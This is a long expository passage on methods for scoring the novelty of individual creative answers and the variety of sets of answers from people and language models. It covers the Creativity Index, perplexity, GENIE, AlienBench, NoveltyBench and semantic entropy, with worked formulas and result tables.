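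Semantic distance works well as a measure of novelty for very short answers. Beaty and Johnson's *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (2021) reports that, in a task where people responded to a noun with a verb, semantic distance had an almost perfect correlation with human ratings of novelty. It had an equally strong but negative correlation with ratings of appropriateness, and only a moderate correlation with ratings of creativity. A verb that is far from the noun is unexpected partly because it doesn't fit, so distance identifies unusual answers but doesn't show which of them are creative.

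Olson and colleagues' Divergent Association Task applies the same idea to a list of words. People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program keeps the first seven valid ones. Seven words form 21 pairs, and the score is the average distance across them, multiplied by 100:

score = (100/21) × Σ *d*(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*)

Three of the published examples show the range:

| Seven words | Score |
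|---|---|
| arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body | 50 |
| bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree | 78 |
| hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin | 95 |

The average person scores about 78. Olson and colleagues gave the test to 8,914 people. Among 50 who took it twice, two weeks apart, scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73. Scores correlated with originality on the Alternative Uses Task at 0.32 in two full samples, and at 0.13 in a larger one that asked for only one use per object.

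Olson and colleagues see it as a strength that the score doesn't depend on the sample. But the program compares each word only with the other six. If a thousand people wrote the hippo list, each would score 95, while a rarity formula would give the list zero. The test was designed to measure a person's ability to make remote associations, and it is a poor measure of whether an answer is new to anyone else.

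A newer approach trains a language model on answers that people have already rated. Open Creativity Scoring, a set of free online tools, now labels its semantic-distance scorer "legacy" and recommends Ocsai, a scorer of this kind that Organisciak and colleagues introduced in 2023. On more than 27,000 answers from nine studies, Ocsai's scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81, close to the level of agreement among human raters. *Multilingual Automated Assessment of Creativity* reports the same correlation for English stories and at least 0.72 for stories in 11 languages. A correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

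Trained scorers also have a comparison set, which is unrecorded and consists of whatever the raters had seen before they rated the answers. A scorer trained on ratings from before smartphones would probably still score the paper clip and the phone card highly.

### Phrases already on the web

Longer texts offer more to compare, and the best-known method looks their phrases up. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text someone could reassemble from snippets on the web. The calculation has four steps:

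1. Choose a minimum phrase length *L*, usually five words.
2. Mark every word that belongs to a phrase of at least *L* words found in the web collection.
3. Calculate the share of words left unmarked, uniq(*x*, *L*).
4. Repeat for longer minimum lengths and add up the shares.

Creativity Index = Σ uniq(*x*, *L*)

Some researchers average the shares instead, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Take the ten-word sentence "At the end of the day time is a landlord", and suppose the collection contains its first six words as a phrase but no other run of five or more of its words. At minimum lengths of five and six, six of the ten words are marked, so the unmarked share is 0.4. At seven, nothing matches and the share is 1. The average over lengths five to seven is 0.6.

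Looking up every possible phrase would take too long, so the method uses DJ Search, which starts with a short phrase at the beginning of the text. It adds the next word if the collection contains the phrase and drops the first word if it doesn't. Each lookup moves one end of the phrase forward, so a text needs at most twice as many lookups as it has words.

A text that is already in the collection scores zero, which is correct for historical novelty but not for psychological novelty. If Boden's schoolgirl happened to use Shakespeare's exact words, the index would count them as copied, even though the thought was new to her. It would probably count the same thought as new if she put it in her own words, although the idea is four centuries old.

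The score also depends heavily on settings that have nothing to do with the text. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, calculated the average version of the index for film plots by people and by language models, using samples from two web collections, the Pile and Dolma:

| Collection | Minimum phrase lengths | Plots by people | Plots by models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
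| Pile | 5 to 7 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Pile | 5 to 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Dolma | 5 to 7 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Dolma | 5 to 11 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

People score higher in every row, by 0.05 to 0.19. The example sentence shows why including longer phrases shrinks the gap. Its average is 0.6 over lengths five to seven but 0.83 over lengths five to eleven, because the four extra lengths each contribute a share of 1. Few texts of any kind repeat eleven words in a row from the web, so adding those lengths pushes every score towards 1. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same collection and the same lengths.

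### Improbable wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds the wording of a text, on the assumption that surprising text is more likely to be new. If the model gives each of the *N* words a probability *P* in light of the words before it, the perplexity is

PPL = (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P_N*)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives the words of "Time is a river" the probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the inverse fourth root of that, which is 4. If the last word is instead "landlord", with a probability of 1/16,000, the perplexity rises to about 22. If it is "of", which makes no sense there and has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 63.

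The nonsense sentence scores highest because perplexity is high for both good surprises and mistakes. For the same reason, researchers use perplexity in opposite ways. Jiang and colleagues treated low perplexity as a sign of a good answer when they compared models' scores with human ratings, while novelty researchers treat high perplexity as a sign of originality. The comparison set is the model's training text, so two models can give the same sentence different scores.

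Saakyan and colleagues calculate perplexity from counts in the training text instead of the model's predictions. For each word, their program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in that text, then calculates how often that run continues with the word. A passage that keeps departing from the training text's wording has high perplexity.

### Scoring one feature at a time

All the measures so far give one number, which doesn't reveal whether a story has a new plot or only a new setting. *GENIE* (2026) scores the features of a story separately. Its comparison set is 3,404 stories that 21 language models wrote in response to 50 prompts. The scoring works as follows:

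1. A language model proposes the features that matter in fiction. The six used are characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.
2. For each writing prompt, a model writes about 17 questions on average, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each to one feature.
3. A model answers every question for the new story and for the stories in the comparison set.
4. A model rates how similar the new story's answer is to each of the others, on a four-point scale.
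5. The novelty of a feature is the average dissimilarity across its questions and all the comparison stories.

In symbols, if *Q* is the set of questions about a feature and *S* is the comparison set, the score is

novelty = (1/|*Q*|) Σ_*q* (1/|*S*|) Σ_*s* [1 − sim(*a_q*, *a_q,s*)]

where *a_q* is the new story's answer to question *q* and *a_q,s* is the answer from story *s*. Imagine two questions about setting and four comparison stories. The new story takes place on the Moon, so on the question of place its dissimilarities are 1, 1, 1 and 1/3, an average of 0.83. It takes place in the present, as do most of the others, so on the question of time they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/3, an average of 0.17. The score for setting is 0.5.

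Because models wrote all the comparison stories, a plot that any reader of novels would recognise can still score high if models seldom use it. *GENIE* lets users choose the comparison set, so they can replace these stories with human ones.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, also score separate features, but against a fixed standard. Their task comes from the psychologist Thomas Ward, who in 1994 asked people to imagine a creature from another planet. Most of the creatures had features typical of Earth animals, such as legs and matching left and right sides, even when professional science-fiction writers invented them. In *AlienBench*, language models describe such creatures, and three AI judges check ten features of each description, including symmetry, sense organs, movement, reproduction and the nervous system. A feature scores 1 if it differs in kind from the Earth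 default, and 0 if it doesn't or isn't described. For movement, a creature that rolls scores 1, while a creature with six legs scores 0 because it still walks. The ten marks are added up and averaged over the judges to give a score from 0 to 10.

One of GPT-6 Astra's creatures, the lanternback, is a six-legged grazer with plates of living glass along its spine and heat-sensing fans on its cheeks. Despite these inventive features, it scored only 2.67 because most of its body follows the familiar body plan.

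Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen tested ten models with six prompts, 30 descriptions per prompt. Overall scores ranged from 3.28 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.55 for Ministral 3 14B, a small open-weight model. A hundred people recruited through Prolific answered the plainest prompt and averaged 1.93, with a margin of error from 1.57 to 2.31. Every model averaged higher on that prompt, from 2.16 to 6.88, but the lowest average was within the human margin of error.

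The models probably lead partly because their descriptions are longer. An omitted feature scores 0, and people paid a fixed sum for a short task have little reason to describe features such as reproduction. Human scores were lowest on the nervous system (5% of marks were departures), reproduction (6%) and communication (7%), which a short description can easily omit. They were highest on sense organs (48%). Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that the score mixes originality with detail, but argue that this fairly reflects the text people receive.

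The prompt affects novelty scores as much as the model does. When the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, every model averaged at least 8.68. When it specified ten times Earth's gravity, GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.34, perhaps because sturdy legs are a sensible answer. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted a model's score by a median of 1.21 points, more than a third of the gap between the best and worst models.

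The fixed standard's defaults also describe a typical land mammal better than they describe animals in general. A jellyfish has radial symmetry, no head, a nervous system spread through its body, movement by jet propulsion and a life stage that reproduces by budding. An accurate description of one could earn five points, which is higher than the average score of eight of the ten models on the plainest prompt. The standard also doesn't deduct points when a creature resembles a stock alien from science fiction, although such aliens probably appear often in the models' training text.

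### Four measures on the same examples

Lu and colleagues tested how well such measures pick out creative work. They collected examples from three areas and divided each collection into a creative and an uncreative group:

- **Film plots.** The creative group contained 150 plots written by people and the uncreative group 150 written by language models.
- **Practical problems.** Unconventional uses of everyday objects formed the creative group, and conventional solutions written by models the uncreative one.
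- **Research.** Introductions to 513 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, ICLR 2024, formed the creative group, and 513 from rejected papers the uncreative one. Lu and colleagues matched the groups on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so that the papers would differ mainly in their contribution.

They then applied the Creativity Index, perplexity, an AI judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model) with a detailed rubric, and a count of *syntactic templates*, which are common sequences of parts of speech. Model-written plots, for example, often follow the pattern "her life takes a turn when she meets", so a text without such templates counts as more original.

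The table gives the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, calculated from the averages and spreads Lu and colleagues report. A large positive number means the measure separated the groups in the right direction.

| Measure | Film plots | Practical problems | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
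| AI judge | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The Creativity Index separated the creative and uncreative film plots almost completely, but not the groups in the other two areas. Perplexity didn't separate the groups in any area. Their scores overlapped almost entirely, and the uncreative group scored slightly higher on film plots and practical problems. Templates did distinguish the film plots, appearing at least once in 77% of the human plots and 97% of the models' plots. On practical problems, however, they were more common in unconventional solutions (39%) than in conventional ones (32%). In research, accepted papers contained templates less often than rejected ones (55% against 63%), but the rejected papers had slightly less repetitive sentence structure on a related measure. Lu and colleagues also tried semantic distance between the five main concepts of each text, on a smaller sample, and it didn't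 separate the groups consistently either.

The good results on film plots may be partly an artefact, because people wrote all the plots labelled creative and models wrote all those labelled uncreative. A measure that only detected machine writing would score just as well. Lu and colleagues left well-known films out of the human group to avoid matches with the web, which probably raised that group's Creativity Index. The models may also have learned from text similar to the web collection, which would lower their scores. The labels are reasonable on average, since annotators preferred the human plot in 88 of 100 pairs.

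The null results on research are weak for a different reason. Conference acceptance is a noisy sign of originality, so even a good measure might fail to distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. Separate evidence is needed on whether experts or AI judges can recognise a new research idea.

The AI judge was also unstable. Lu and colleagues ran it three times on the same 20 practical problems. It gave the same verdict all three times on only 40% of them, and the correct verdict all three times on about 15%. When they asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. With only 20 cases, the true rate of consistency could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

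In the same study, the judge's average scores separated the groups of film plots fairly well. But its accuracy was 51%, no better than chance, when a plot counted as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. That pass mark was too high for the judge's scores, and only 3 of the 300 plots met it, all of them written by people.

Saakyan and colleagues are more optimistic about AI judges. On a separate set of texts, their best AI judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than a phrase-based measure did.

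### Paraphrase, length and nonsense

Rewording a text without changing its ideas can raise its novelty score. *GENIE* includes a direct test of this. A model rewrote 100 stories, changing one feature at a time, such as the setting. It also paraphrased them, keeping the content the same. A good measure of new content should react to the changes and ignore the paraphrases. The table gives the average change in score, again in standard deviations, for *GENIE*, the distance between embeddings of whole stories, and the Creativity Index with the 3,404 model stories as its collection:

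| What changed | *GENIE* | Embedding distance | Creativity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| Wording only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 |

The Creativity Index rose more when a model reworded a story than when it gave the story a new plot. The *GENIE* score barely changed. The paper counts embedding distance as robust to paraphrase because rewording changed the raw distance very little, but that change was twice as large as the one from a new plot.

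The test favours *GENIE* somewhat, since models wrote both the edits and the questions that detect them. The rewritten stories could also be strange, and one was narrated collectively by canned goods. Even so, the result for the Creativity Index agrees with a smaller check by Lu and colleagues, who scored film summaries from three websites. The sites described the same plots in different styles, and a common template appeared in 70% of the summaries on one site, 85% on another and 5% on the third.

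Giving longer or more answers can also raise a person's novelty score. When a study adds up rarity points, a person who lists 20 uses for a brick has four times as many chances to name a rare one as a person who lists five. In one of Olson and colleagues' samples, originality on the Alternative Uses Task correlated at 0.63 with the number of uses listed. Averaging the points removes the direct advantage, and the Divergent Association Task avoids it by scoring seven words from everyone.

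Wordiness also affects semantic distance. Olson and colleagues note that "do a collage" and "cut out pieces to glue to a poster for a collage" get different scores as uses for a magazine, although they express the same idea. *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes scoring an answer by its most distant word instead of all its words together, and finds that these scores agree better with human ratings of multi-word answers.

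Short texts can also get higher novelty scores if the comparison set contains long ones. One prompting technique that *GENIE* tested seemed to make models' stories more novel, but those stories were about 100 words long, while the ones in the comparison set averaged 488. The paper concludes that the comparison isn't representative.

Nonsense is the most serious problem, because random output can outscore every genuine attempt. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave the Divergent Association Task to a range of language models, 500 times at each temperature, and compared them with a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary. No family of models outscored the random program at any temperature. The study used a newer embedding than Olson and colleagues did, because the older one tends to exaggerate how far rare words are from other words. Most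 models also scored higher when prompted to maximise their score on the test, which suggests that familiarity with the test helps.

The test can still be useful for people, who seldom choose words at random and whose scores are related to their results on other creativity tests. But a high score is poor evidence of creativity in a machine that can easily produce random words. Nakajima and colleagues therefore add a cue word that every answer must relate to, so the task measures novelty and fit together.

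Boden made a similar point about people. A computer can combine ideas endlessly, but unless an intelligible link connects them, the result is like shaking marbles in a bag. *GENIE* used a reward model to discard incoherent stories before measuring anything, because they scored as highly novel.

Saakyan and colleagues examined nonsense in fiction by asking 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. Half the passages came from stories in the *New Yorker* and the rest from language models. The writers judged whether selected expressions made sense alone, made sense in context and were original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The study collected 8,618 such judgements.

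The odds that an expression was judged creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in perplexity, a measure of how rare its phrasing is. But about 91% of the judgements on expressions in the top quarter for phrase novelty were that they were not creative. This partly reflects how few expressions were creative overall, since the writers found only about 7% of them original.

The reverse error was also common, as about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". Its phrases are all ordinary, but the writer who chose it praised how it foreshadows what is coming. By contrast, GPT-5 described someone praying in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". That phrase is almost certainly new, but a writer judged it out of place in the passage.

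People's rare phrases made as much sense in context as their common ones. In text from the OLMo models, rarer phrases were less likely to make sense, and the effect was stronger in the newer and larger model. The same phrase-novelty score can therefore be a better sign of originality in human text than in model text.

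## How is the variety of a set of answers scored?

A high score for one answer doesn't show how much a system's answers vary. Suppose someone asks two chatbots for a metaphor about time, and both reply that time is a landlord who raises the rent every year. A judge would have to give both replies the same score. But if a hundred people asked, one chatbot might offer dozens of metaphors while the other repeated the landlord metaphor every time. To detect this difference, an evaluator has to collect many answers to the same prompt and measure their *variety*, or how much they differ from one another.

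Few benchmarks score the variety of a model's answers. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged each model on a single answer or its best one. Such tests can't detect *mode collapse*, the tendency of a model to keep returning to a few answers when many would do. The paper prints five GPT-4o replies to a question about the best car to get in 2023, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people who answered the same question named eight different cars.

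### Counting the distinct answers

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that different people should answer differently. Of these, 100 were written for the benchmark and cover random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), loosely specified factual requests ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and matters of opinion. GPT-4o picked the other 1,000 from WildChat, the archive that Infinity-Chat also draws from. The model under test answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1, without seeing its earlier answers.

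The next step is to sort the ten answers into groups. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. Raters can use this rule to decide whether "time is a river" and "time is a stream" are one metaphor or two, although they may still disagree about what would benefit a user.

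To apply the rule automatically, the team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the remaining 100. This classifier agreed with the human label on 79% of the test pairs, according to the main text (an appendix gives 71%). With so few test pairs, a result of 79% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 86%. The grouping then works as follows:

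1. The first answer starts a group.
2. The classifier compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group.
3. The answer joins the first group that matches. If none does, it starts a new group.

The number of groups at the end is the *distinct* score, which runs from 1 to 10. It probably understates the variety of models that give many different answers, because a new answer adds to the score only if it avoids a false match with every existing group. If each comparison had an independent 10% chance of a false match, a new answer compared with six groups would be wrongly placed in one of them nearly half the time.

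### Adding quality and patience

A count of groups rewards nonsense, since ten incoherent answers would all differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a utility score based on an imaginary user with limited patience. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability *p*, which the benchmark sets at 0.8, and otherwise stops. An answer earns credit only if it starts a new group. Its credit is a quality score *u* from 1 to 10, which comes from a reward model. For *k* answers,

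utility = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*ᵏ) × Σ *p*ⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × *u*ᵢ

where newᵢ is 1 if answer *i* starts a group and 0 if it repeats an earlier answer. The fraction in front scales the result so that *k* different answers worth 10 each score 10. For three answers, the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which add up to 2.44.

| Three answers, in order | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer three times, worth 8 | 8 / 2.44 | 3.28 |
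| Worth 8, then a repeat, then a new answer worth 6 | (8 + 0.64 × 6) / 2.44 | 4.85 |
| Three different answers worth 8, 6 and 6 | (8 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.64 × 6) / 2.44 | 6.82 |

The score depends on the order of the answers. If the answer worth 6 comes first in the middle row and the one worth 8 comes last, the score falls to 4.56. A repeat earns nothing even when it improves on the earlier version, so a model that writes a clumsy story and then tells the same story well gets credit only for the clumsy one.

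When *p* is close to 0, the user reads one answer and the formula reduces to an ordinary quality score. When *p* is 0.8 and there are ten answers, the weights add up to about 4.46, so a model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 10/4.46, or about 2.24.

### What the counts showed

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2024 or early 2025 and all since superseded. Five of them show the range:

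| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most varied answers, but their poor quality left its utility below GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B, which is also small, was nearly as varied and had the highest utility. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely more than a model that repeats one perfect answer. Larger models in a family tended to repeat themselves more, although the Llama models didn't follow this pattern exactly. In the Gemma 2 family, the distinct score fell from 5.66 to 3.25 to 3.03 as size increased.

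For a human comparison, eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and three of the models answered them eight times each. The paper shows the human averages only as lines on a chart, but it prints the answers to four prompts. The eight people gave eight different horse names, eight different cars, seven different Fields Medal winners and seven different rolls of a 20-sided die. Eight different answers isn't always the right target, since eight rolls of a fair 20-sided die produce about 6.7 different numbers on average. The authors all came from one institution, which would tend to make their answers more alike, but they also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have made their answers more varied.

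The three models fell short of the human baseline when they answered independently, but roughly reached it when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. Instructions can also increase variety when a model can't see its earlier answers. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told DeepSeek-R1 to write a random string of characters and use it to choose its answer. On the WildChat prompts, this raised its average from 3.39 to 5.25 distinct answers out of eight, and its utility from 4.08 to 4.86. A low distinct score therefore shows how a model responds to a plain prompt, which is how most people use it, rather than the most variety it can produce.

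The leaderboard on NoveltyBench's website gives every model exactly one more distinct answer than the paper does, for example 3.88 instead of 2.88 for GPT-4o. A December 2025 rerun of GPT-4o mini, reported in Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench* documentation, gave 2.62 distinct answers, close to the paper's 2.65. The rerun used a smaller reward model, and utility rose from 3.11 to 3.55. That change is larger than the utility gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so utility scores from different reward models can't be compared.

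Scores for the newest models on NoveltyBench itself are scarce. A table of creativity benchmarks in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs* (2026) has none for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, counted distinct answers out of ten for more recent models, using other prompts and an AI judge to form the groups:

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten |
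|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.56 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, scored 2.49 on NoveltyBench. The two scales are therefore probably similar, though one model is weak evidence. If they are, the models of 2026 repeat themselves about as much as GPT-4o did. The *MemBubble* prompts should even have favoured variety, because the researchers kept only those that drew varied answers from a language model in a trial.

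### Average similarity

Jiang and colleagues measured repetition without sorting answers into groups. They had 25 models answer 100 Infinity-Chat queries 50 times each. For every model and query, they averaged the cosine similarity between answer embeddings over all 1,225 pairs of answers. Cosine similarity is 1 minus semantic distance, so identical texts score 1. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the model-query combinations.

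Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine words. Jiang and colleagues then pooled all 1,250 answers to each query and selected the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would have come from one if every model had its own distinctive ideas.

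Across 42 models, answers were only slightly less similar on the more open queries (average similarity 0.800) than on the less open ones (0.837). The split was rough because a query counted as more open if any one of three raters thought it allowed more than 20 answers, and the raters often disagreed. The small gap may mean that models' answers vary little more when a question is more open, or that the labels barely separate the two kinds of query.

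Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different queries, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same query share a subject, a language and usually a format, so some similarity is expected. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how much similarity comes from this alone in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. Pairs that answered the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

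Some repetition remains after this correction. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The eight-model figure is harder to interpret. Fifty answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing. Nobody has calculated what 25 truly varied writers would produce.

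Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the study's best-known example, in which answers to "Write a metaphor about time" appeared to form two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. They collected 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. The labels included 37 different comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, while a weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The answers were therefore heavily concentrated on one idea rather than two, with many rare alternatives. The average similarity between answers from the same model, measured on metaphors about 12 topics, was 0.805, so the newer models had not become noticeably more varied on this measure.

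The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they didn't use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### How alike are people's answers?

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied a human baseline from an existing collection of chat answers written by volunteers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer every prompt 50 times. The average similarities were:

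| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The gap between one model and different people, 0.200, was positive in every language. It also appeared with two other embedding models and with a measure that uses no embeddings and counts the four-character sequences two texts share. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the result.

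Comparing repeated samples from one model with answers from several people is unequal, because a person who answered the same question 50 times would repeat themselves too. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult one model. When they compare different models with different people, which is more equal, the gap is 0.093, less than half as large. In Basque, different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

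Low similarity between answers isn't always a good sign. The smallest models looked varied in some languages because their output was incoherent. Unlike NoveltyBench, an average similarity doesn't include a quality score, so someone has to read the answers to notice this.

A related measure, the *Vendi score*, converts the similarities within a set into an effective number of different answers. Two identical answers count as 1, two wholly unrelated ones as 2, and two with a similarity of 0.8 as about 1.4. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models that had only learned to predict text scored higher on continuations of Reddit conversations than the same models after *instruction tuning*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

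Instruction tuning may reveal the repetition more than create it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable*, added a few invented metaphors to a model's training examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model still tended to compare time to a river, and it began to use a far-fetched metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it. A single example of a metaphor the model already tended to use made that metaphor more frequent.

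### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* combines grouping with the model's own probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to detect *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use it as a measure of variety. It needs no reference answers, because it compares a model's answers only with one another:

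1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the Shannon entropy of the group totals, with each group's share of the probability in place of the share of raters who chose a score.

Suppose a model produces "Time is a river" with a share of 0.5, "Time flows like a river" with 0.3 and "Time is a thief" with 0.2. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. Semantic entropy groups the first two because they mean the same thing, so the shares become 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. Adding ten more phrasings of the river metaphor would not change the semantic entropy as long as the two groups kept the same shares.

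Entropy also reflects how evenly answers are spread across groups, which a count of groups ignores. A model that gives one answer nine times and another once has two groups, as does a model that gives each answer five times, but their entropies, based on the number of answers in each group, are 0.47 and 1. *MemBubble* reports this simpler version of entropy, which doesn't require the model's probabilities. In its experiments, when models were connected to memory systems that store users' stated preferences, the number of distinct answers fell by 25% on average and the entropy by 34%. The prompts concerned the same broad subject as a stored preference but a different situation, so users might well have wanted a wider choice.

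Tan, Choy and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 50 problems that call for an unusual use of everyday objects. Three people compared the solutions of three models in pairs and chose the model with the wider range of ideas. Agreement with the majority choice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for semantic entropy, 0.49 for cosine similarity and 0.35 for a measure of shared phrases. With only 50 problems, semantic entropy's lead over cosine similarity could easily be due to chance. The method sampled ten possible next steps at each point in a solution and continued with the most probable one. It therefore measured the variety of next steps along one path, which may differ from the variety among complete solutions.

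High semantic entropy means different things for different tasks. If a model names Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra in turn as the capital of Australia, high entropy is a sign that it is guessing. If the task is to write metaphors about time, the same entropy would count in the model's favour. An evaluator who uses semantic entropy to measure creativity must therefore establish that the task is open-ended and check separately that the varied answers are good.

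### New one at a time, alike together

An AI system can beat people on the novelty of single answers and still produce a less varied set. Every model in *AlienBench* averaged more departures from Earth's animals than people did on the plainest prompt. In the best-known demonstration, a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some short-story writers could use ideas from a language model and others worked without help. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

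The two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose 100 people each write a metaphor about time, and nobody mentions a landlord. Another 100 people ask a chatbot for one, and it compares time to a landlord for all of them. Each landlord metaphor gets the maximum rarity score of 1 when compared with the first group's answers, because none of them match it, even though the second group produced only one idea. If the second group's answers are added to the comparison set, landlord metaphors make up 100 of the 200, and their rarity score falls to 0.5.

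Each writer in this example gains by accepting the suggestion, as long as few others receive the same one, but readers who see all the metaphors lose variety. A benchmark that scores answers one at a time measures only the gain. Whether the loss matters depends on the use. Zhang and colleagues point out that people may want consistent answers when they ask for a recommendation, and that consistency is essential in fields such as healthcare. A publisher choosing among 100 stories, or a laboratory deciding which ideas to test, has more reason to care about variety across the whole set.

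Asking several models recovers part of the variety, since Davey and colleagues found that answers from different models were less alike than repeated answers from one. The gain can be small on specialised work. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), 12 leading models from four companies read a research paper and proposed hypotheses to extend it. Their proposals were so similar that asking several models added only limited variety over asking one model several times.

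## Can people or AI judges tell whether a research idea is new?

Before spending months on an idea, a scientist wants to know whether someone has already carried it out. To tell whether the idea is new, a judge has to compare it with everything researchers have published, and no judge has read all of it. A single earlier paper is enough to show that the idea isn't new, but that paper may be decades old, come from another field or use different words. For example, a student might propose that payment servers attach a number to every order and ignore repeats. Software engineers already do this and call the number an "idempotency key", so a search for the student's own phrases could miss the earlier work.

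Showing that an idea works doesn't answer the question either, since even a valid proof may repeat an old one.

### How a novelty check works

Most automatic novelty checks follow the routine of a careful reviewer:

1. A language model rewrites the idea in a standard form, such as its goal, method and planned experiment.
2. A program searches an index of research papers for related work.
3. A language model compares the idea with the papers found.
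4. The system turns the comparisons into a verdict or a score.

The last step needs a rule for how different an idea has to be. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, its mechanism or its method of evaluation, so an idea can be novel even if it borrows its method. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, prompted models to look for solutions in other fields, and one suggestion was to predict how a drug spreads from an implant with a model of groundwater pollution. This idea counts as novel if no retrieved paper has used a groundwater model for that purpose. The rule is lenient, because an old method applied to an old problem also passes if the experiment that tests it is new.

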